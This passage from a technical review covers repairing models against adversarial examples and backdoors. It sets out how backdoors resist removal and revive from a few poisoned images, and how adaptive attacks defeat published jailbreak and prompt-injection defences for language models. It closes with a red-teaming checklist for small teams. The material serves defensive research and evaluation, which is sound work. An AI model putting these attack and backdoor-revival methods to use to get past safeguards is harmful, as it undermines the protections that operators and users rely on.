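Sangfor needs about 30 examples of a new threat to update its filter, and Peng and colleagues trained their filter on one jailbreak of each kind plus generated variants. By contrast, the leading CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of images and still fail on about a quarter of images altered by an attacker.

Most of this difference comes from the kind of weakness being repaired. A planted trigger or a single style of jailbreak is a narrow fault, and a few examples can be enough to find and remove it. Sensitivity to small alterations is a general property of what a model has learned, and there is a mathematical reason to expect removing it to take much more data.

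### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a very simple problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ* + σ · noise

Here y is the class and θ* is a fixed, unknown pattern whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation σ that grows as the fourth root of d.

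The learner can estimate the pattern from n labelled examples by multiplying each by its class and averaging them:

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

To classify a new input with d entries, the linear classifier multiplies each entry by the matching weight in w, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total is positive. If the noise level σ is not too large, a single training example is usually enough to bring the error rate down to 1%. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d to withstand an attacker who can change every entry by up to ε.

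Suppose the inputs are 32 by 32 colour pictures, so d = 3,072, and every entry of the pattern is 1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is ¼. With one training example, the total for a new input of class +1 has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 1,440, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. The noise is five times as large as the pattern, but most of it cancels out when the classifier adds up thousands of entries.

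As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the attacker's changes all lower the total, together reducing it by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. After one example, w is mostly noise, and its entries have an average size of about 4. The attack therefore lowers the total by about 3,125, enough to make the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in w from 5 to about 1.6. The attack then lowers the total by only about 1,160, and the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

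In general, the noise in w shrinks as σ/√n, so the attacker's advantage disappears once n is well above ε²σ². Since σ² grows as √d, ε²σ² grows as ε²√d, which is the term in the theorem.

For the small colour picture, √d is about 55. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to √d, so doubling a picture's width and height doubles that number. The number itself is not 55, because the full formula also contains ε² and an unspecified constant.

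Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, any algorithm gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of the pattern has only small entries, so the attacker can subtract that estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The learner then can't distinguish the two classes and can only guess. Training only the weights where adversarial gradients concentrate, as SAFT does, saves memory, but the limit still applies.

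However, the limit depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry of an unattacked input is exactly 1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Adding a similar step to networks for MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, greatly reduced the data they needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

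Real photographs may also contain less noise than the theorem assumes. The theorem applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge of the pattern, whereas a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about pictures. This may be why Umrajkar could give CLIP some resistance to attack with only about 400 labelled pictures.

Experiments on real pictures fit the theory reasonably well. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with PGD. It classified nearly all the attacked training pictures correctly, but only 47% of attacked test pictures. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training pictures than accuracy under attack did.

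### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Most of the extra examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under attack into two parts. The first is the model's error on ordinary inputs, and measuring this requires labelled examples. The second is how often a small alteration changes the model's answer, which can be measured without labels by comparing its answers before and after the alteration.

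Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a training method. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, used it to label the unlabelled ones, then ran adversarial training on both sets. They proved that, in the two-class model, this method needs only as many labels to achieve robustness as ordinary training needs to achieve accuracy, provided there are enough unlabelled inputs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) contains a similar proof that starts from a single labelled example.

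On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 55.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 84.9% to 89.7%. The pictures improved accuracy under attack only when used with adversarial training. Ordinary training on the same pictures gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. On SVHN, using true labels for the added pictures instead of a classifier's predicted labels raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

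The owner of a deployed classifier can use it to label new data. The delivery firm's vehicles could photograph far more signs than its staff could label, and the existing classifier gets most unattacked signs right. But the pictures have to be relevant. In the two-class model, if only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, Carmon and colleagues' result requires twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered inputs.

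A model owner without enough real pictures can generate more with a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures plus different numbers of generated ones. It uses adversarial attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Generated pictures | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
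| None | 34 layers | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | 28 layers | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | 28 layers | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | 70 layers, wider | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first million pictures added about eight points. The next 19 million added four, with six times as many epochs of training. Part of the improvement in the last row probably comes from the much larger network.

The generator had itself been trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, so this method helps an owner with a few hundred photographs only if someone has already trained a generator on similar pictures. Even without using generated pictures, Huang and colleagues raised a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71% by training it to make its internal activations resemble those of the diffusion model.

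### Choosing which pictures to use

A classifier learns more from some pictures than from others, so training on a well-chosen subset might work nearly as well as training on the whole collection. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes a method for selecting pictures near the boundary between two classes, where a small alteration is most likely to change the predicted label. The method runs each unlabelled picture through an ordinary classifier and clusters the activations from just before the last layer. A picture almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres probably lies near a boundary. The method also keeps some pictures from farther away, because training mostly on borderline cases led to overfitting.

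The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when the extra pictures come from a 500,000-picture collection like the one Carmon and colleagues used. The classifier scored 49.2% without any extra pictures and 58.6% with all of them.

| Extra pictures used | Chosen by clustering | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| 50,000 | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| 100,000 | 57.8% | 54.2% |

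A well-chosen fifth of the pictures therefore gave almost the full benefit. Training time also fell from 28.5 hours to 14.8, but this had little to do with the choice of pictures. The run with all the pictures took longer because it continued for twice as many epochs. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped that run at the same epoch as the smaller one, it had already reached 57.6%.

Selection made more difference with generated pictures. Generating a million pictures and training on them took 61.0 hours and gave 58.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning the generator to produce mostly more useful pictures, and generating only 200,000, reduced the total time to 15.7 hours and gave 57.4%. Stopping the million-picture run at the same epoch gave 55.9%.

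All these runs also used the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, so only the extra data shrank. A test on chest X-rays is closer to the situation of an owner with little data. Ghosh and colleagues trained with about 680 labelled X-rays and about 5,300 unlabelled ones. Accuracy under attack was 58% with all the unlabelled X-rays, 56% with a chosen tenth and 53% with a random tenth. The two classes were equal in size, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. The attack was strong, but the result suggests that a few hundred labelled pictures are unlikely to produce general robustness.

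Researchers disagree about which pictures are best. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) keep the easy ones, for which the loss changes little when the input changes. Compared with other selection methods, they report accuracy under attack up to 5% higher with adversarial training and up to 7% higher with ordinary training. The two results may be compatible, because Ramesh and colleagues train on the selected pictures alone, while the other study adds boundary pictures to a large labelled set that already contains plenty of easy ones.

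### Removing a backdoor with clean pictures

A backdoor is a much narrower fault, and the model doesn't need it for ordinary inputs. The owner usually doesn't know the trigger, so most repairs start from a small set of clean, correctly labeled pictures and aim to keep only what the model needs to classify them.

Fine-tuning continues training on the clean set, in the hope that the model will stop responding to the trigger. Fine-pruning first runs the clean pictures through the network to find units that stay almost inactive, since these may respond to the trigger instead. It then removes those units and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy.

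Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) finds unusually sensitive units by making small changes to their weights, chosen to raise the loss on clean pictures as much as possible. In a model with a backdoor, such changes can make the model output the attacker's label even without the trigger. ANP removes the units most responsible. All these methods need access to the weights, as Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) note for the repairs in their software toolbox, *BackdoorBox*.

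The main public comparison is *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting. Its fine-tuning and fine-pruning defences use 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) repeated part of the benchmark several times and counted a backdoor as removed if its trigger afterwards worked on at most 5% of images. It also included NAD, which fine-tunes the model to imitate the internal activations of an already fine-tuned copy.

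Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each removed the BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a small visible patch, in all 11 runs. They succeeded in only 1 of 69 cases against four other attacks, whose triggers are faint and spread over the whole picture. ANP removed the backdoor in at least half the cases for each of those four attacks. But the amount of pruning in the benchmark was based on how often the trigger still worked, which an owner can't measure without knowing the trigger.

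Wu and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because fine-tuning changes a model only to the extent that it makes errors on the clean pictures. In one test, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. The model already classified 99% of the clean pictures correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed its response to the trigger. With 10% poisoned, the model classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more and weakened the backdoor. An attacker who poisons less data may therefore leave a backdoor that is harder to remove.

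Details of the original training also matter, even for the simplest attack. In Xu and colleagues' own setup, which used a slightly different network and half as much poisoned data, fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor in only one of eight runs. Changing only the learning-rate schedule in the original training cut the three methods' successes in the benchmark from 33 of 33 runs to 15. A company that bought its model may know none of these details.

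### How many clean pictures a removal takes

Some methods remove the backdoor even with too few clean pictures, but damage the model's accuracy. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tested its method with clean sets equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. The trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero in every case. But on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 94.23% to 70.17% with the 1% set. That set has about 390 pictures for 43 kinds of sign, or about nine of each, which is close to what the delivery firm has. With the 5% set, about 2,000 pictures, accuracy was almost the same as with the 10% set.

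Xu and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind by running fine-pruning on a CIFAR-10 model that had no backdoor. The model lost 3.79 percentage points of accuracy when the clean set was 1% of the training data and 0.28 points when the clean set was all of the training data.

Other backdoors survive even when the owner has a fairly large clean set. *BadTime* (2025) describes an attack on models that forecast measurements over time, such as weather readings. The attacker builds the trigger from pieces of real data, so it activates the same parts of the network as ordinary inputs, and pruning leaves those parts in place. Much of the backdoor survived fine-tuning, pruning and fine-pruning when the clean set was 5% or 10% of the training data. Almost all of it disappeared only when the clean set reached 50%, which is nearly enough data to train a new model. Forecasts on clean data stayed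 accurate throughout, so an owner could not use their accuracy to tell whether the repair had worked.

### Backdoors that come back

A trigger that has stopped working may still have left traces in the weights. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training repaired models for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures. A few of these (fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the original data poisoned) contained the trigger and had the attacker's label. The trigger's average success rate returned to about 82% in models repaired with ANP and 85% in models repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method.

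Models that never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same 1,000 pictures, so the repaired models must have kept something from the original attack. The experiment doesn't show that training on clean data alone would revive a backdoor. The danger is greatest for an owner who keeps updating a model with outside data, since the attacker would need to slip only a couple of dozen pictures into a later batch.

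Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired model. They retrained a copy of it until the trigger worked again. They then trained a small network to alter each picture, by up to 16/255 per pixel value, so that the repaired model answered as the copy did. Changes of that size can fool a model that never had a backdoor, so they penalized changes that also worked on a more thoroughly repaired model.

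In that more thorough repair, the owner knows the trigger and fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled pictures that contain it. The trigger's success rate stayed low even after the extra training. Examples of the fault are therefore more useful than clean pictures. If the delivery firm's staff notice that a yellow sticker makes the classifier misread stop signs, they should photograph signs with the sticker and include those pictures in the repair.

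The comparison also suggested why other repairs fail. Min and colleagues examined models whose weights lay on a straight line between the original and repaired weights. Most repairs had moved the model only a short way from the region where the backdoor works, so a little training could move it back. Fine-tuning with the real trigger had moved it farther. Their method, path-aware minimisation, imitates that fine-tuning with an estimate of the trigger. At each step it computes the gradient at a point between the original and repaired weights, which pushes the repaired model farther from the backdoor region. The backdoor was then much less likely to return.

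### Retraining only the last layer

A model can also have a narrow fault that nobody planted. Suppose trees stood behind 95% of the speed-limit signs in the training pictures and only 5% of the stop signs. If the classifier treats the background as evidence separate from the sign's shape, seeing trees multiplies the odds of a speed-limit sign by 19. It may then misread a stop sign on a wooded road, even though it can recognise the sign's shape.

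The last layer of an image classifier computes each class's score as a weighted total of features, numbers that the earlier layers extract from the picture. If shape and background affect different features, the owner can correct the classifier's reliance on the background by changing only that layer's weights. The owner collects a balanced set, for example 50 pictures of each of the two signs with trees and 50 of each without. In these 200 pictures, the trees don't help predict which sign is shown, so retraining the layer moves the weights of the tree features towards zero and makes the classifier rely more on shape.

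Retraining only the last layer takes very little data or computing power. A vision transformer of the size used in the traffic-sign tests produces 768 features, so a last layer for 21 classes has only 16,128 weights. The program can run each picture through the rest of the network once, store the features and fit the new layer in seconds.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in work cited by *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), argued that retraining the last layer is enough to stop a model relying on misleading cues, but others have since questioned whether it always is. The owner has to know what the misleading cue is and find pictures that go against it, which may be rare. The owner can then discard common pictures to balance the set, or keep them and give the rare ones more weight in the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose those weights.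 *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) instead rescales the features before fitting the layer, so that they vary equally and independently.

None of this helps if the earlier layers mix the misleading cue with the features the model needs. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found this problem in a backdoored traffic-sign classifier built on someone else's pretrained network. Two established removal methods, applied only to the final classification layers, gave unsatisfactory results with every size of clean dataset tested, because the features for the backdoor's trigger and the signs were entangled.

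## Whether a repair survives an attacker who adapts

Many of the best scores for small repairs come from attacks that someone prepared before the repair existed. Neddo and colleagues' adapters, for example, scored about 98% on traffic signs altered to fool the unpatched classifier. The argument against relying on such tests has four steps:

1. Researchers usually test a repair on attacks made for the old model.
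2. Real attackers can respond to the new model by changing their attacks.
3. A repair can stop the old attacks without removing the weakness behind them.
4. A fixed test therefore gives only an upper limit on the repaired model's security.

Fixed tests are more common in some fields than in others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, use a fixed attack strategy. By 2020, nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with some kind of adaptive test, though many of those tests were too weak.

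Attackers can adapt to a repair most easily when they have their own copy of the model, or when a public chat service lets them keep rewording a request. A fixed test on new examples is enough for accidental faults, such as a classifier that fails in fog or a language model that mishandles typing errors, because there is no attacker to adapt.

The conclusion follows from what robust accuracy means. If A is the set of attacks that the threat model allows and a₀ is the one the tester used, then

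robust accuracy = min over a in A of accuracy(a) ≤ accuracy(a₀)

An adaptive test also gives only an upper limit on robustness, because the tester may miss the best attack, but this limit is usually much closer to the true value than the one from a non-adaptive test. A lower limit requires a proof, such as the one behind the certified radius in randomised smoothing.

Fixed tests can also rank repairs in the wrong order. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared two prompt-based defences. A self-reminder restates the model's safety obligations, and spotlighting marks part of the prompt as material to read but not obey. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed jailbreaks succeeded about equally often against the self-reminder (8.0%) and spotlighting (7.0%). When the attacker could adapt, the success rate was 16.3% against the self-reminder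 and 31.3% against spotlighting.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two fine-tuning methods on GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better than activation consistency training in fixed tests but worse against adaptive prompt injections, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against activation consistency training.

### Hidden gradients

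A defence can look strong because it makes the gradient useless to the tester. For example, a defence might round an image's pixel values before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero almost everywhere. PGD then stays where it started, and the tester records a failed attack. Small changes can still fool the classifier, and an attacker who searches for them without relying on this gradient will find some.

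*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways gradients can become unreliable. Operations such as rounding can leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness can make the gradient from any single run misleading. In a long chain of repeated calculations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. A diffusion purifier uses both randomness and a long chain of calculations, so it is particularly easy to test badly.

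They also listed five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds more often than one with full access to the weights.
- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the picture without limit.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
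- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

Each sign is a result that a properly working attack could not produce. For instance, an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a stop sign with a picture of a different sign, so accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy stops falling at 20%, the attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

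A defence may hide its gradients without showing any of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which studies defences that add random noise inside the network. They object that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but had no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each original paper had set for the attacker. Guo and colleagues' image transformations had kept accuracy at 30 to 60% against an attacker who didn't know about them, but accuracy fell to 0% under the new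 attack.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at half the perturbation limit ε. These results did much to persuade researchers that only retraining on attacks gave a lasting repair.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and got past all of them. In most cases, they could reduce accuracy to that of an undefended model.

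Almost all of the thirteen papers included an adaptive test, but many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not adapt it to the new one. One defence used a component designed to hide gradients, two years after the 2018 paper. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing.

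The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen cannot be used to estimate how many published defences fail. But they reported every defence they picked, so they did not leave out any that survived.

### Diffusion purification before and after

Diffusion purifiers were also published with adaptive tests. DiffPure (2022) originally scored 70.64% under AutoAttack, in a test that used an estimate of its full gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered that score to 46.88%.

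Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reached almost the same figure with a different method. They found that the usual gradient estimate depends too much on a numerical solver, and that a shorter version of the purifier gives a more useful gradient. They also found that PGD, averaged over the purifier's randomness, was a stronger test than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure at 63.60%.

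In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in the gradient calculations of earlier re-tests. The purifier MimicDiffusion had scored over 92% accuracy because its original test computed no meaningful gradient. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Purifier | Re-test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | *DiffAttack* | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.38% | 46.84% |
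| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | Lee and Kim | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | Lee and Kim | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| MimicDiffusion | Kassis and colleagues | 92.67% | 25.78% |

The last figure is for a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each picture. The vote matters because a random purifier treats the same picture differently each time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a picture once understates the danger if the attacker can submit it again. If an altered picture fools the classifier on 10% of runs, it will fool it at least once in ten runs 65% of the time, but a majority vote over ten runs would almost never be wrong.

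Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 17.19% when one error in ten runs counted as a success for the attacker, and at 39.45% with a majority vote. When they made broad, smooth changes to the image instead of fine-grained ones, accuracy fell to about 3% even with voting. This last attack uses a different threat model, which limits how different the image looks rather than how far each pixel value moves.

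The newest purifiers reportedly withstand even this. In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests, a version of DiffPure scored 0% under the smooth attack, while a version of TARO that also uses a model of attackers' changes scored 90.10%. The same version of TARO scored 87.50% under AutoAttack with the full gradient. Those scores would put it well ahead of the best adversarially trained network, but they come from its own designers' tests on 64 and 128 pictures. DiffPure's designers also tested it against adaptive attacks, and its score fell by more than 20 points within about a year, so TARO needs a retest by another team.

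*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) compared attackers who knew about the purifier with attackers who did not. In the test, a shopping agent reads a web page with five products and chooses one. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255, to make the agent choose it. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

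| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion at one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression worked mainly because the attacker was unaware of it. Diffusion purifiers kept more of their protection, but Lin and colleagues describe those scores as upper limits because the gradient is so hard to compute through the purifier. The 80.8% in the last row could mean that extra noise improves protection, or only that it makes the purifier harder to test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives one reason for caution, which is that a common shortcut in testing assumes a purifier hardly changes its input. That is nearly true of JPEG and blurring but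 false for diffusion, so the shortcut makes diffusion look stronger than it is.

### Defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models (*The Attacker Moves Second*). They used adaptive attacks, as the 2018 and 2020 papers had for image classifiers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

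The defences failed against adaptive attacks, whatever method they used. Attacks on Spotlighting and another defence based on the wording of the prompt had success rates as low as 1% in fixed tests and above 95% in adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. On a selected set of tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on every test.

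Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they gave their attackers ample computing power. When they attacked filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could hide. The filters stayed the same throughout, so the results are strong evidence against releasing a filter and never updating it, but the study did not test a filter that its owner retrains after each new attack.

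Studies from 2026 have found the same pattern with smaller gaps. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, using several models. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed excellent. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one in a few cases, mostly with weak defences.

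*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that scored best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed. The fixed tests used 420 cases, but the adaptive tests used 40 that were already known to be vulnerable, which may explain part of the difference.

Some researchers now report such failures in their own work. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) introduces a detector for unsafe prompts and describes an adaptive attack that succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests. The detector flagged none of the 50, although the attack was not aimed at it. The paper therefore claims only that the detector finds new unsafe prompts from people who are not trying to evade it.

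It is less clear how well rules enforced outside the model withstand adaptive attacks. Some systems use ordinary code to decide which actions an agent may take, regardless of any instructions in the text it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some designers have attacked their own systems, but that nobody has yet tested these systems as a group as thoroughly and independently as the defences that failed.

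### Attackers with limited knowledge, attempts or time

Secrecy gives a defender limited protection. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request hidden and checks whether it takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A vandal gets few chances to test a sticker on the delivery firm's passing vehicles, but could buy the same classifier and practise at home. If the firm has changed its own copy, a vandal who practises on the original can't adapt to the repair, so the firm gains something by keeping the repair private.

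Limits on an attacker's attempts can matter more. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a test with 21 scenarios in which an attacking model revises its approach after each response. The attacking model's first attempt succeeded only 0 to 1% of the time. A service that requires accounts can block a user after several suspicious requests, but people can open new accounts. A spam filter or a downloaded model can't limit attempts.

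Some tests now include such limits. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows its attacker ten rounds and, for defences that raise alarms, counts an attack only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. For the company with the customer assistant, this is a more realistic test than unlimited search, as long as someone acts on the alarms.

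### The case for quick and layered repairs

Supporters of rapid response and layered defences can accept all of these results, since they already expect some attacks to succeed. They argue that a repair is worth having if it makes attacks harder or shortens the time for which an attack works. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so a repair that cuts p from 50% to 5% raises the average from 2 attempts to 20. This will put off someone who types each attempt by hand for fun, but it will hardly affect someone whose program makes thousands of attempts for a few dollars.

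The value of speed depends on how quickly attackers recover. Suppose they need a hours to find a new attack after each repair, and the owner needs r hours to notice and block it. The system is then open to attack for a share

r / (a + r)

of the time. With Sangfor's update time of about 20 hours and the six hours it took to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a system would be open 77% of the time. If attackers needed the 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's defence, it would be open about 1% of the time. These figures come from different systems and mix working hours with clock hours, so they are only an illustration. They do suggest that fast repair works best on top of a defence that is already hard to break.

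Layering defences helps only if they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that pass both. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences for image classifiers were not much harder to defeat than their parts. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, adaptive attacks on the language model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 45.0% of the time against the layered defence, 15.3 percentage points less than against its self-reminder layer alone, but on Llama the layered defence had no clear advantage over the self-reminder.

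Researchers could test the case for quick and layered repairs in several ways. They could measure how often attacks succeed, with and without the repair, as attackers use more attempts, time or money. If the two success rates soon become equal, the repair makes attacks only slightly harder. Researchers could also let the same attackers return after every update and record how long each new success takes. Rapid response is working if those times grow, or at least stay much longer than the time a repair takes. To test layered repairs, they could remove one layer at a time and attack the remaining layers with full knowledge of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) takes a related approach, working out when combining safeguards is worthwhile and testing with attackers who know the defence they face.

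### A test for a team with little compute

A small team can't match the effort behind these re-tests, but it can avoid the commonest mistakes.

1. Before testing, write down what the attacker may change and know, how many attempts and hours the attacker has, and what result would count as failure.
2. Run the old attacks on both the old model and the repaired one. If they rarely worked on the old model, they can't show that the repair helps.
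3. Add attacks of a kind that played no part in the repair. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends these as well as adaptive attacks, because they show whether the repair extends beyond the examples behind it.
4. Attack the whole repaired system, including any filter or purifier. For an image classifier, 200 steps of PGD on 100 pictures take 20,000 pairs of passes, less than half as many as the delivery firm's fine-tuning. A random defence needs about 20 times more, to average over its randomness. For a chat model, ask someone who knows the repair to spend a day trying to get past it. Coding assistants can help with this. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, they raised attack success against three defences by up to 50 to 60%.
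5. Check that the image attack is working. Look for the five signs of hidden gradients, and run the attack for longer on some of the pictures. Lin and colleagues extend theirs from 60 steps to 180. If accuracy is still falling, the attack has not finished.
6. Count an input as broken if any of the attacks broke it, and report how many inputs were tested. With 100 inputs, a score near 50% could be wrong by ten points either way. If no attack succeeds on 60 inputs, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%.
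7. Repeat a shorter version after every update, including updates from the supplier. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for a later point release.

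## What a repair breaks elsewhere

A repair can withstand every attack it is tested against and still leave the owner worse off, because the weights it changes also produce the model's other answers. The repaired model may immediately mislabel ordinary pictures. Other problems appear only after many repairs, or when a customer fine-tunes the repaired model and the old fault returns.

### Lost accuracy on ordinary inputs

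Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In the SAFT tests, it lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 percentage points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the features that make a classifier accurate can be the ones an attacker changes most easily.

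They prove this for a simple problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature of each input equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The input also has d weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But for class +1, the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

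An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

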